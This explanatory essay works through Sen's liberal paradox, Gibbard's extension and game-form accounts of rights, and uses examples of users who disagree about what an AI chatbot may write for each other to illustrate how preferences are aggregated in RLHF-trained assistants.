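# Sen's Liberal Paradox and the Aggregation of Preferences about AI Behaviour

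## What does it mean to combine people's preferences about an AI's behaviour?

Sen's liberal paradox is a theorem in social choice theory, the study of how a group can reach one decision when its members' views differ. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1970) proved that no method of collective decision can always follow unanimous preferences and also let each of at least two people settle one matter of their own. The theorem is about societies in general, and its usual examples involve books and wall paint. Decisions of the same kind now arise whenever a company builds one AI system for many people who want different things from it. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) described the field's central question as how anyone can reach cogent judgements about a society whose members have such diverse preferences, concerns and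 predicaments.

Suppose two people, P and L, use the same AI chatbot and disagree about whether it may write sexually explicit fiction. P, who is cautious, does not want such stories and would rather the chatbot didn't write them for L either. L, who is permissive, wants them and thinks it would do P good to read one. The dispute is hard to settle because each has a view about what the other receives. If each cared only about what they received themselves, the chatbot could write the story for L and leave P alone.

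*Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, calls a preference private when a person cares only about their own allocation or experience, and nosy when they care about outcomes that affect others. Despite the name, most of the chapter's examples of nosy preferences are respectable, such as not wanting strangers to see bomb-building instructions or wanting an assistant not to reveal other people's personal data.

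### The terms of the theory

An *alternative* is a complete description of one possible outcome, including who receives what. "The assistant writes explicit fiction" is too vague to be an alternative because it doesn't specify who receives the fiction. For P and L, three alternatives are enough to produce the difficulty that Sen found: only P receives the disputed story (x), only L receives it (y), or nobody does (z). A fourth alternative, in which both receive it, isn't needed here.

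A *preference ordering* is one person's ranking of all the alternatives from best to worst, with ties allowed. Suppose P ranks z first, then y, then x. He would like nobody to get the story, but if somebody must, he would rather it were L than himself. L ranks y first, then x, then z. She wants the story herself, would next like P to have it, and least wants it to go unwritten.

An ordering doesn't show how strongly a person feels. P's ordering is z, y, x whether he finds the story faintly distasteful or appalling. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who gave social choice theory its modern form in 1951, left out strength of feeling deliberately. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, he thought there was no meaningful way to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. He also held that preferences depend both on people's "tastes" in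 what they themselves consume and on their "values" about society. P's reluctance to read the story is a taste and his objection to L's reading it is a value, but his ordering combines the two, so someone who sees only the ordering can't tell which is which.

A *profile* is a list of preference orderings, one for each person. Here the profile is z, y, x for P and y, x, z for L. An *aggregation rule* is a method that turns each profile into a collective ranking or choice. Examples include majority rule and dictatorship, which always copies the ordering of one person named in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* pictures a rule as a table with a row for every admissible profile and the group's decision at the end of each row. A rule therefore fixes the decision for P and L's actual preferences and for any other admissible preferences they might have had.

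Theorists then ask which conditions a reasonable rule should meet. The *Pareto condition*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, requires that if everyone prefers one alternative to another, the collective must prefer it too. P and L both rank y above x, since neither thinks that P is the better recipient, so the collective ranking must also put y above x. They disagree on the other two pairs, so the condition doesn't apply there. Such a mild condition is hard to object to. Arrow thought that one could dispute it only on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want".

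*Unrestricted domain* requires the rule to give an answer for every logically possible profile. One person can order three alternatives in 13 ways, counting ties, which makes 169 profiles for two people and 2,197 for three. P and L together have only one profile, but Arrow required the rule to cover every profile because people choose a rule before they know what preferences it will have to combine. A developer who fixes an assistant's policy before release is in much the same position. The next cautious user might rather take the story himself than see L have it, and the rule must give an answer for his preferences too.

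Arrow allowed for exceptions when some preferences can be ruled out in advance. If a group is dividing a pie, and everyone already knows that each member cares only about the size of their own slice, the rule need not account for people who want less pie. It is unclear whether anyone knows that much about the users of an AI system.

The remaining two terms concern liberty. A person is *decisive* over two alternatives if the collective ranking of the two always follows that person's own. If L is decisive over y and z, the group ranks y above z whenever she does, however strongly P objects. A dictator has this power over every pair of alternatives. L would have it over one pair, y and z, which differ only in whether L receives the story. Similarly, x and z differ only in whether P receives it.

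Someone who believes that what an adult reads is her own business will place the choice between y and z in L's *personal sphere*, the matters that a person is entitled to settle alone. The personal sphere is a moral idea, and decisiveness is its formal counterpart. Sen based such a claim on the personal nature of the choice, regardless of how strongly other people feel about it. The formal apparatus does not determine which pairs of alternatives are personal. Reasonable people can disagree about whether asking an AI system for a story is as private as taking a novel from one's own shelf.

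For P and L as described, all of these demands are compatible. If L is decisive over y and z, y goes above z. If P is decisive over x and z, z goes above x. The Pareto condition puts y above x. The ranking y, z, x satisfies all three, so L gets her story and nobody sends it to P. But this is only one of 169 profiles, and unrestricted domain requires that the demands can be met together in every one.

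### How an assistant comes to reflect many people's judgements

In practice, developers use people's judgements less directly than by feeding orderings from P and L into a formula. The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It starts from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Such a model can continue L's request with an explicit story or with a polite refusal. To make one more likely than the other, the developer hires people, usually called annotators, to compare answers. An annotator sees a request and two candidate answers and marks the better one, often with written guidelines at hand. The developer uses many such comparisons to build a second program, the *reward model*, which takes a request and an answer and returns a number. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting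 it until the answers that annotators preferred tend to get higher numbers than those they passed over. The reward model can then score answers that no annotator has seen.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.) The result is a single assistant, shaped by many people's judgements, that answers both P and L. As *Aggregation* points out, annotators may disagree about which answer is better, so the training has to combine their judgements somehow, whether or not anyone chose a rule for doing so. This differs from the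 textbook picture because an annotator typically compares two pieces of text and does not rank x, y and z, which are outcomes that specify who ends up with the text.

Annotators are also only one of several groups with a stake in the result. Users such as P and L have the most obvious stake, since they receive the answers. Some people who never use the assistant may have more to lose than any user, such as a real person depicted in L's story or someone whose home address an answer reveals. Annotators' own tastes and values can influence the training directly, while users' views may influence it late or not at all. Developers choose the annotators and write their guidelines, and they have commercial and legal interests in what the assistant produces. The wider public also has a stake, including people whom L's story will never affect but who would prefer that no machine wrote such things.

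The groups overlap, and it is not obvious how much say each should have, or over what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an aggregation rule is defined only for a fixed set of individuals, so majority rule among two people is a different mathematical object from majority rule among three. Whoever chooses these individuals therefore makes a decision about the assistant's behaviour before looking at anyone's preferences.

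### Majority rule and private life

Majority rule is a natural first choice for combining many people's preferences, and there is a respectable argument for it. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule for choosing between two alternatives that handles every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, and responds in the right direction when somebody's vote changes.

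With three alternatives, majority preferences can form a *cycle*. Suppose three outsiders vote on the case of P and L. The first ranks the alternatives x, y, z; the second ranks them y, z, x; the third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so whichever alternative the group picks, most of its members would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet published this in 1785. Arrow later showed that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. With more than two alternatives, no rule can satisfy a short list of mild conditions, among them the Pareto condition and unrestricted domain.

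Sen had a different objection to majority rule, which arises even with two alternatives and no cycle. Suppose that most of an assistant's users would prefer that L not receive her story. Majority rule then ranks z above y, and L does not receive it. The rule has worked as intended by treating all voters alike, which here means that L's opinion about her own reading counted for no more than a stranger's.

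Sen opened his paper with this objection, that majority decision is illiberal, and illustrated it with cases more ordinary than explicit fiction. With everything else in society held fixed, if you prefer pink walls to white ones, society should let you have pink walls, even if most of the community would like to see yours white. Whether you sleep on your back or your belly should likewise be up to you, even if a majority is "nosey enough" to feel that you must sleep on your back. Holding everything else fixed narrows the claim to two alternatives that differ only in the colour of your walls. You can ask to be decisive over that pair without claiming any say over the rest of the world.

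Sen made his demand for personal liberty as weak as he could. He required a rule to let at least two people each decide how one pair of alternatives is ranked, rather than to protect everything in everyone's personal sphere. The rule did not have to protect anyone else's private life at all. He asked whether any rule could meet this requirement and still follow unanimous preferences, whatever the people involved wanted.

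## Why can no rule guarantee both personal liberty and unanimity?

Sen stated his theorem in two versions, which differ in how much liberty they ask for. In the stronger version, every individual is decisive over at least one pair of alternatives, a condition that he called liberalism. The weaker version asks this for only two individuals, a condition known as *minimal liberalism*. (The chapter *Aggregation* gives that name to the stronger condition, which makes no difference for P and L alone, since a society of two has nobody left over.)

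With the weaker condition, the theorem is that no social decision function can satisfy unrestricted domain, the Pareto condition and minimal liberalism together. A *social decision function* is an aggregation rule that, for every profile, gives every finite set of alternatives at least one best member, meaning one that the collective ranks at least as high as every other in the set. In any society of two or more people, a rule that satisfies liberalism also satisfies minimal liberalism, so no social decision function can combine liberalism with the other two conditions either.

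Minimal liberalism has to give two people a protected choice because a dictatorship could satisfy a condition that protected only one person's. If P were dictator, he would be decisive over his own reading, and the Pareto condition would also hold, since P prefers anything that everyone prefers. The two conditions can conflict once L must have a protected choice as well.

### The prude and the book

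Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel whose British publisher stood trial for obscenity in 1960. Either P reads it (x), L reads it (y), or nobody does (z).

P is a prude. He would most like nobody to read the book, but if one of them must, he would rather read it himself than expose L to it, so he ranks the options z, x, y. L would like somebody to read it, and she would enjoy P having to read it even more than reading it herself, so she ranks them x, y, z.

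P and L had almost the same preferences about the chatbot's story, and those preferences caused no difficulty. The only change is that both now rank x above y, whereas before both ranked y above x. If only one of them had changed, they would disagree about that pair and the Pareto condition would not apply to it.

Suppose now that each of them is decisive over his or her own reading. P may settle the choice between x and z. He prefers z, so the collective must rank z above x. L may settle the choice between y and z, and she prefers y, so the collective must rank y above z. Finally, both prefer x to y, so the Pareto condition puts x above y. The collective ranking runs x, y, z and then back to x. It is a cycle, and each possible choice breaks one of the conditions:

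| Choice | What the collective ranks above it | Condition that the choice breaks |
|---|---|---|
| x: only P reads | z, because P would rather not read | P's liberty |
| y: only L reads | x, because both prefer it | Pareto condition |
| z: nobody reads | y, because L would rather read | L's liberty |

If P and L each decide about their own reading, P leaves the book alone and L reads it, which is y. Both prefer x, but to bring it about, someone has to press the book on P, who doesn't want to read it, and keep it from L, who does. It is hard to see that as giving people what they want.

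The argument uses only the two rankings, so it applies equally to a P and an L who have the same preferences about a chatbot's explicit story instead of a book.

### The proof for any two protected pairs

The book example covers only rules that protect these particular choices. Another rule might make P and L decisive over other pairs, so the general proof has to show that, for any two pairs the rule protects, some profile makes it impossible to meet all the conditions. The two pairs may be the same, share one alternative, or share none.

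Suppose P and L are both decisive over the same pair, a and b. If P prefers a to b and L prefers b to a, the collective must rank a above b and b above a, which is impossible. This contradiction arises without the Pareto condition, because the rule gives two people the power to decide the same ranking.

*One alternative in common.* The proof follows the book example. Call the shared alternative z, P's other alternative x and L's other alternative y. Suppose P ranks them z, x, y, L ranks them x, y, z, and everyone else ranks x above y. By unrestricted domain, the rule must handle this profile, which produces the same cycle as before. Adding more alternatives doesn't remove the problem, because a social decision function must find a best alternative in every finite set, including {x, y, z}.

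*Nothing in common.* Suppose P is decisive over a and b, and L over c and d. For instance, P might choose between pink and white walls in a world where L sleeps on her side, while L chooses between her back and her belly in a world where P's walls are blue. Let P rank the four alternatives d, a, b, c and let L rank them b, c, d, a. Everyone else may copy either of them. Then:

- P's liberty puts a above b.
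- Everyone prefers b to c, so the Pareto condition puts b above c.
- L's liberty puts c above d.
- Everyone prefers d to a, so the Pareto condition puts d above a.

This cycle has four members, and again nothing in it is best.

Gammie (2008), in *Some classical results in Social Choice Theory*, wrote out the argument in a form that a computer can check. His file on the theorem, *Theory Sen*, goes through seven cases, one for each way the pairs of alternatives over which two people are decisive can overlap. The pairs can coincide in two ways, share one alternative in four ways, or share none. He remarks that these details give no further insight. The key point is that two decisive people, together with unanimity, are enough to complete a cycle of the kind Condorcet found in majority voting.

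Sen's proof still works if decisiveness is weakened so that each person's preference binds the collective in only one direction. In the book example, the collective need only follow P when he prefers not to read and L when she prefers to read. This gives P a right to refuse the book and L a right to read it.

Two rights of refusal, however, could not produce a cycle among x, y and z. One could put z above x and the other could put z above y, but a cycle places z directly above only one alternative, so it could use only one of these rights. Unanimity would have to supply every other step. The person whose right was used would then agree with every step in the cycle, which is impossible for anyone with a consistent ranking. So with these three alternatives, the conflict requires someone who has a claim to receive the disputed thing.

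### Why it does not help to ask only for a choice

A library with one copy of a book only has to decide who gets it, not rank x, y and z, but it still faces the same problem. As the table above shows, whichever alternative it chooses, the collective ranks another one higher. The collective preferences form a cycle, so no alternative comes out on top, even in a tie. Drawing lots doesn't help, because the draw still has to end in x, y or z.

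Sen stated his conditions for pairs of alternatives, however, so one could take them to govern only choices between two options and leave the choice among three unregulated. A rule could then pick z over x, y over z, and x over y when only two options are available, and pick x when all three are. This rule respects both liberties and unanimity in every choice between two options.

This makes P's liberty oddly fragile. He may refuse the book when the only options are that he reads it or nobody does. Once L's reading it is also possible, P has to read it, even though leaving it unread is still an option. Anyone who believed in P's right to refuse would be unlikely to accept a right that works like this. According to Sen, the only argument for going without a best alternative is that the other conditions may be irresistible.

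Restating the conditions so that they apply to choices from any set closes the loophole. The Pareto condition then forbids choosing an alternative when everyone prefers another that is available. Liberty forbids choosing one member of a person's protected pair when that person prefers the other and it is available. In the book example, these bans together exclude x, y and z, so the impossibility returns. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives the theorem for rules that choose without ranking. With more than two alternatives and at least two people, no such rule is both Pareto and liberal.

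### How the result differs from Arrow's

Besides unrestricted domain and the Pareto condition, Arrow's theorem relies on two assumptions that Sen did not need.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the collective ranking of two alternatives to depend only on how individuals rank those two. If P and L keep their views about x and y but change their minds about z, the collective ranking of x and y must stay the same. The condition therefore links a rule's results on different profiles. Sen's proof doesn't need this link, because in each case it applies its conditions to a single profile and shows that they conflict.

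The other is *transitivity* of the collective ranking, which means that if the collective ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, it must rank a at least as high as c. Sen required less than transitivity, "merely the existence of a best alternative in each choice situation" (quoted by Saari in *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*).

Arrow's result no longer holds under this weaker requirement. Gammie verified this with a simple rule that ranks a above b if at least one person prefers a and nobody prefers b, and otherwise treats the two as tied. The rule has no dictator, satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions except transitivity, and always leaves a best alternative.

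Applied to the book, it puts x above y, because both P and L prefer x. They disagree about the other two pairs, so z ties with both x and y. The ranking isn't transitive, since y ties with z and z ties with x, but y does not tie with x. Still, nothing beats x or z, so the collective can choose either.

The rule cannot protect anybody's liberty. L would rather read the book than leave it unread, but the collective ranking treats these as tied because P objects. P would rather not read it, but the ranking treats his two options as tied as well, because L wants him to read it. Each of them has a veto over the other's private choices. Accepting ties and intransitive rankings therefore avoids Arrow's result but not Sen's.

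Saari thinks the difference is smaller than it looks. He knows of no example of Sen's paradox in which the collective ranking contains ties, and without ties, a ranking that has no cycles is transitive. He also argues that both theorems have the same cause, and his explanation shows where the cycle comes from.

If P and L both had circular preferences, each preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, the Pareto condition alone would force the collective ranking into a cycle. This would be unsurprising, because the individual preferences were already incoherent.

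If P is decisive over x and z, and L over y and z, then P's view of y and z cannot affect the result. Reversing it turns his circular preferences into the ranking z, x, y. L can likewise reverse her view of x and z, which gives her the ranking x, y, z. These are the rankings from the book example. In the table below, a dash marks the view that cannot affect the result.

| | x or y? | y or z? | x or z? |
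|---|---|---|---|
| P prefers | x | – | z |
| L prefers | x | y | – |
| Collective ranks higher | x | y | z |

The table is the same for the circular preferences and the sensible ones, so a rule that respects both liberties and unanimity has to produce a cycle in either case. Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, report a proof that one can construct every example of the paradox by starting from circular preferences that everyone shares and then changing the views that the rule ignores.

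Saari concludes that the theorem is not very troubling. He argues that minimal liberalism restricts us to rules too crude to distinguish coherent preferences from incoherent ones, so we shouldn't expect coherent results from them. This seems right about the mechanism, but it is a less convincing reason not to worry. The information the rule leaves out is P's opinion about L's reading, and somebody who thinks L's reading is her own business wants that opinion left out.

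Saari and Petron also prove that in every cyclic profile, each member of society suffers at least one *strong negative externality*. This occurs when one person's protected choice contradicts another's ranking of a pair, and the other person ranks at least one alternative between the two. L's protected choice puts y above z, for example, but P ranks z first and y last. P's protected choice puts z above x, but L ranks x first and z last. "Strong" refers only to positions in a ranking, so P's feelings may be mild.

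They also show that no cycle can arise if people lose their decisiveness whenever using it would have this effect on someone. In the book example, P and L would each lose the right to decide about their own reading because the other minded. The mathematics does not settle the moral question of whether such an objection should count for so much.

### How special the troublesome preferences are

The theorem shows that for every rule there is at least one profile on which the rule violates some condition. It does not show that a rule fails on most profiles, or on the one that a real group has.

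In the smallest case, with two people, three alternatives and no ties, each person has six possible rankings, which makes 36 profiles. As before, let P be decisive over x and z, and L over y and z. Half of P's rankings put z above x, and half of L's put z above y. Grouping the profiles by how P ranks x and z and how L ranks y and z therefore gives four groups of nine.

| P's own reading | L's own reading | Profiles | Cycles |
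|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers not to read | Prefers to read | 9 | 1 |
| Prefers to read | Prefers not to read | 9 | 1 |
| Prefers not to read | Prefers not to read | 9 | 0 |
| Prefers to read | Prefers to read | 9 | 0 |

If neither wants to read, z is best and there is no conflict. If both want to read, z comes last, and the collective can put x or y first, following unanimity if there is any. The conditions can conflict only when exactly one person wants to read. Suppose this is L. The two liberties then give the order y, z, x, which violates the Pareto condition only if both people prefer x to y. P must therefore rank the options z, x, y, and L must rank them x, y, z, as in Sen's profile.

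The other troublesome profile is its mirror image. P ranks the alternatives y, x, z, and L ranks them z, y, x. P now wants to read the book, but would like it even more if L read it. L would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it herself than have P read it. P's liberty puts x above z, L's liberty puts z above y, and unanimity puts y above x.

Two of the 36 profiles produce a cycle, and a rule can satisfy every demand on the other 34. Allowing ties adds profiles but no cycles, since every step of a cycle needs a strict preference. Adding a third person with no protected choice makes cycles a smaller share of the total, because that person must also agree about x and y for the Pareto condition to apply. Without ties, 6 of the 216 profiles for three people produce a cycle, or 1 in 36, compared with 1 in 18 for two people. Protecting more people's choices would create more ways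 for a cycle to arise.

These fractions are not estimates of how often the conflict occurs among real people. Estimating that would require asking them about their preferences. The count gives every ranking the same weight, but real preferences cluster. Among people who care only about what they read themselves, Sen's profile never occurs, because P would be indifferent between L reading the book and nobody reading it. The profile might be quite common in a community where people who disapprove of the book feel a duty to stop others from reading it, and the rest enjoy seeing them uncomfortable.

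Sen's conflict also requires the people who disagree to share a preference. Suppose P wants nobody to have a story and L wants it for herself. A rule that leaves each of them to decide about their own reading can settle that disagreement. Sen's conflict arises only if they would also both rather P had the story than L. *Aggregation* applies the paradox to content moderation, where one user's preference for free expression conflicts with another's preference for a safe environment. The chapter describes this as exactly the tension that Sen found, but the example as described lacks the shared preference.

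## Do personal rights conflict with one another, and does it help to treat them as powers to act?

Sen's proof needs a unanimous preference to complete its cycle. In *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974), the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that personal rights somewhat broader than those Sen required can form a cycle without a unanimous preference.

Sen required only that each of two people be decisive over one pair of alternatives. Suppose P may choose between white and pink for his bedroom walls as long as L's walls are white. It would be odd to take that choice away when L paints hers pink, since his bedroom is still his. Suzumura (2007) presumes in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* that such reasoning led Gibbard to a stronger condition that makes each person decisive over every pair of alternatives that differ only in that person's own affairs.

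### Two bedrooms

P wants his walls to match L's, and L wants hers to differ from his. Each can paint their own walls white or pink, so there are four outcomes, one at each corner of the square below. Every arrow points to the outcome the collective must rank higher. The vertical arrows come from P's rights and the horizontal ones from L's.

| | L paints white | | L paints pink |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
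| **P paints white** | both white | → | P white, L pink |
| | ↑ | | ↓ |
| **P paints pink** | P pink, L white | ← | both pink |

If both rooms are white, L would rather have hers pink, and she has the right to choose its colour. Once L's room is pink, P would rather have his pink too. L then prefers white, and once her room is white, P also prefers white, which brings both rooms back to white. Even without the Pareto condition, any outcome the collective chooses overrules either L or P about their own bedroom.

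If there are no ties, one in eight profiles produces a cycle. Each person can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 profiles. P's rankings divide evenly among four combinations of the colour he prefers for himself when L's room is white and the colour he prefers when it is pink. He therefore wants to match L in six rankings, wants to differ in six, and prefers one colour whatever L does in the other twelve. L's rankings divide in the same way. A cycle arises only when one person wants to match and the other wants to differ. P is the one who wants to match in 6 × 6 = 36 profiles, and L is in another 36, which gives 72 of the 576. In the book example, where each person had one protected pair and a cycle also required a unanimous preference, the figure was one in eighteen.

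A rule can avoid these cycles by protecting fewer pairs. According to Suzumura, a rule can respect a set of rights on every profile if and only if the rights contain no *critical loop*. A critical loop is a path through the alternatives that returns to its starting point, where each step is a pair that somebody may decide and the steps do not all belong to the same person. The four sides of the square form one. In the book example, P's right joins x to z and L's joins y to z, but no right joins x to y, so the rights alone form no critical loop, and the cycle is complete only when unanimity ranks x and y.

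Removing one side of the square would restore consistency. For example, P could be free to choose his colour when L's room is white but not when it is pink. But it's hard to think of a reason for this restriction that has anything to do with P's bedroom.

### Protecting only unconditional preferences

Gibbard's repair keeps all four sides of the square but limits which preferences count. A preference about one's own walls is unconditional if it holds whatever the other person does. Someone who prefers white to pink whether the other person's walls are white or pink has such a preference. P, who wants to match L, does not, because his favourite colour changes with L's. Under the repaired condition, the collective has to follow a person's preference between two colours only if that preference is unconditional.

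Rights of this kind can't form a cycle by themselves. A cycle would have to return P's walls to their original colour. If one step changes them from pink to white because P prefers white, another has to change them back because he prefers pink, but nobody unconditionally prefers each colour to the other. With more than two colours, P's own preferences among them would have to form a cycle.

Gibbard's repaired condition gives each person a say over many pairs, but a weaker say than Sen's condition does. Sen's lets P decide one pair whatever his other preferences are. Under Gibbard's, P's wishes about the colour of his own room don't count when they depend on the colour of L's. This may seem harsh on P, who might reasonably think that wanting to match is as good a reason as any for choosing a colour.

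Gibbard proved that even the repaired rights conflict with the Pareto condition. To see how in the book example, suppose both people can read the book, because the library buys a second copy or because the disputed item is a story that a chatbot can write for each of them. There is now a fourth outcome, in which both read it. From best to worst, P's ranking is "nobody, only P, only L, both", and L's is "both, only P, only L, nobody". Their rankings of the original three alternatives have not changed.

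| | L reads | L does not read |
|---|---|---|
| **P reads** | both read: P's worst, L's best | only P reads: second for each |
| **P does not read** | only L reads: third for each | nobody reads: P's best, L's worst |

Each person's preference about their own reading is now unconditional. P would rather not read whether or not L does, and L would rather read whether or not P does. P's right puts "nobody" above "only P", and L's right puts "only L" above "nobody". Both prefer "only P" to "only L", so the Pareto condition puts "only P" above "only L", which completes the cycle.

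The table has the structure of a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which the police question two prisoners separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. Here, whatever the other does, P does better by not reading the book and L does better by reading it. If both choose this way, only L reads the book, though both would have preferred that only P read it.

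Every conflict between the repaired rights and the Pareto condition in this two-by-two setting is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each person has an unconditional preference about his or her own reading. The rights then rank the outcome in which both get their way first and the outcome in which neither does last, with the other two in between. Unanimity can create a cycle only if both people prefer the last outcome to the first, because on every other pair that could complete a cycle, at least one person's preference matches the rights' ranking. Given each person's preference about his or her own reading, only one ranking per person puts the last outcome above the first, and it is the ranking of a prisoner's dilemma. The two people's preferences about their own reading can combine in four ways, so 4 of the 576 profiles produce a conflict, or one in 144.

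One of those four changes a conclusion from the three-alternative case, where two rights of refusal could not produce a cycle. Suppose the book is a useful but dull guide to dental hygiene. Neither P nor L wants to read it, but each cares enough about the other's teeth to read it if the other would then read it too. If each exercises the right to refuse, nobody reads it, though both would prefer that both did. So once two people can receive the same thing, the conflict can arise even if nobody has a claim to receive it.

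### Rights as permitted actions

Several critics thought that these puzzles came from a mistake about what a right is. Sen and Gibbard both described a right as a claim on the collective ranking. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick instead treated a right as a power to act. His example was his own right to choose whether to live in Massachusetts or New York. His choice fixes one feature of the world, and other people fix other features by exercising their rights. A collective ranking then applies to whatever choices remain, if any.

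On this view, P paints his room, L paints hers, and the result is the pair of colours they choose. Nobody consults a collective ranking of the four possible outcomes.

Later writers made the idea precise with a *game form*, which lists the people involved, the actions open to each, and the outcome of each combination of actions. It leaves out people's preferences, and adding them turns it into a game. To describe a right, one lists the actions its holder may take and those that others must not take in response. For example, P may paint his walls either colour, and L must not repaint them.

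Game forms can also describe rights that depend on what somebody else does first. For example, L has no right to attend P's party unless he invites her. She may not use threats to make him invite her, but if he does invite her, she may go or stay at home.

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors gave the first explicit formulation along these lines in 1981, though he listed what each person could bring about rather than their actions. P can confine the result to the two outcomes in which his room is white by painting it white, or to the other two by painting it pink. Theorists call such a list of powers an *effectivity function*. The economist Robert Sugden described rights directly through people's available actions in *Liberty, Preference and Choice* (1985). Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, regard the two descriptions as expressing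 basically the same intuition. Neither description mentions preferences, whereas Sen's does.

### Why free choices can violate Sen's condition

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura argued in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992) that Sen's condition gives the wrong result for ordinary free choices. Their example was two people choosing shirts, one a conformist and the other not, but the bedroom example shows the same thing.

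Suppose P prefers matching rooms, ideally white, but would rather have the pink room if they differ. From best to worst, he ranks the outcomes: both white; both pink; P pink and L white; P white and L pink. L ranks them: P pink and L white; P white and L pink; both white; both pink. Neither knows what the other wants or will do.

Both are cautious, so each picks the colour whose worst possible result is less bad. P paints pink because the worst he can then get is his third choice, while painting white risks his last. L risks her last choice with pink and only her third with white, so she paints white.

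P now has a pink room, L has a white one, and P wishes he had chosen white. The outcome he got and the one he wishes for differ only in the colour of his own walls. If he is decisive over that pair, the collective has violated his right. Yet he bought the paint himself, and nobody interfered. Gaertner and colleagues conclude that he may regret his choice, but his right was not violated. They show that, given suitable preferences, the same problem arises for each of the other protected pairs. It does not depend on people being cautious, because one can construct similar examples for other ways of choosing under uncertainty.

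They also explain why the two rights clash. If P wants the rooms to match and is decisive over both pairs that differ only in his walls, the collective must reject both outcomes in which the rooms differ, so P has the power to guarantee that they match. An ordinary right to paint one's own bedroom doesn't include this power, because whether the rooms match also depends on L. L, who wants the rooms to differ, likewise has the power to guarantee that they don't match, so the collective can't satisfy both rights.

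If P and L have only the power to choose their own colours, the contradiction disappears. Every combination of colours is a possible outcome, and whichever one occurs, both have exercised their rights. The circle of preferences remains, but it now describes what P and L would do if they could keep repainting. L would repaint to differ from P, P would repaint to match L, and the cycle would never end.

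Pattanaik and Xu also conclude something that casts doubt on using any aggregation rule for such matters. Suppose P and L keep the same preferences but become optimists, so each picks the colour that could lead to his or her favourite outcome. L still paints white, but P now does too, so both rooms end up white. The outcome has changed even though the preferences and options haven't. A rule that turns each profile into one collective decision can't allow for this, though the change seems perfectly acceptable in a society that lets people choose the colour of their own walls.

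They defend a weaker version of Sen's condition, in which a person's preference binds the collective only when the protected pair are the only two options. If L owns only white paint and P knows it, P can foresee the outcome of choosing each colour, so he will choose the outcome he prefers, as the weaker condition requires. When L has both colours, P is choosing between gambles, and his preference between two complete outcomes no longer determines what he should do.

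This is the same restriction to pairs that looked so unattractive in the library example, but there the library decided who would read the book. Pattanaik and Xu note that with a single copy, which either person might want, who gets it is a matter of allocation, and P and L can't settle it by acting independently. A right that lapses when a third option appears seems worthless if somebody else makes the decision, but the lapse seems less worrying if P holds the brush throughout.

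Sen offered decisiveness only as a necessary condition for having a right, so it's no objection that the condition leaves things out. The bedroom example is a stronger objection because the condition fails there even though P's right seems intact. But the example works only because P's preference about his own walls depends on L's. Gaertner and colleagues say that Sen's formulation avoids the difficulty if the features of the world that a person doesn't control don't affect how that person ranks the options, but they think this is seldom true.

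In the book example with two copies, P prefers not to read and L prefers to read, whatever the other does, so neither has to guess what the other will do. If each acts freely, only L reads, and this outcome also ranks highest under their rights as Sen describes them. Sen's account and the account of rights as powers to act therefore agree on what liberty requires here, but under both, P and L prefer another outcome to the one that results.

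### The outcome that both people like less

Treating rights as actions therefore removes the conflict between one person's rights and another's, but not the conflict between rights and unanimity. In *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997) distinguished several senses in which rights, described as a game form, can be inconsistent with the Pareto condition. They also identified the properties of a game form that cause such an inconsistency under different notions of *equilibrium*. An equilibrium is, roughly, a combination of actions that people have no reason to depart from. In the most familiar kind, introduced by the mathematician John Nash, nobody can do better by changing only their own action.

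The book example is an inconsistency in a strong sense. The only equilibrium is for P to leave the book alone and for L to read it, though both would prefer the reverse. Each has one action that is better for them whatever the other does.

Other examples are less clear. Suppose P and L both want matching bedrooms, both prefer pink to white, and neither can find out which paint the other has bought. If both paint pink, they get what both like best. If both paint white, both like the result less, but neither can do better by repainting alone, so this is an equilibrium too. Whether their rights conflict with unanimity depends on what "conflict" means, because their rights allow the best outcome but also a bad one that might persist.

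Sen's conditions don't conflict in this example, because both people's rights and unanimity are compatible with pink walls for both. But describing rights as actions shows that free people can still end up with something nobody wanted because they fail to coordinate. Sen's formulation leaves this out. This problem is also much easier to solve than the problem of the book, since P and L only have to talk to each other before going to the paint shop. Talking alone would not solve the problem of the book, because each would still do better by breaking any agreement.

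### Sen's reply

Sen accepted that it matters how a choice comes about, and Gaertner and colleagues acknowledge that he made this point in *Liberty and Social Choice* (1983). A man who always chooses vegetarian food loses something if somebody serves it to him without asking, even though his dinner is the same. But Sen denied that liberty consists only of direct control.

A Hindu may want to be cremated according to Hindu rituals, but once he is dead, other people will decide whether to follow his wishes. If they do what he would have chosen, it seems natural to say that they have respected his liberty in a personal matter. If they bury him instead, saying that they didn't prevent him from doing anything would be a poor defence. Sen's account of rights easily covers this case because it depends on whether the outcome matches what the person wanted, not on who brought it about. Liberty of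 this kind is sometimes called *indirect liberty*.

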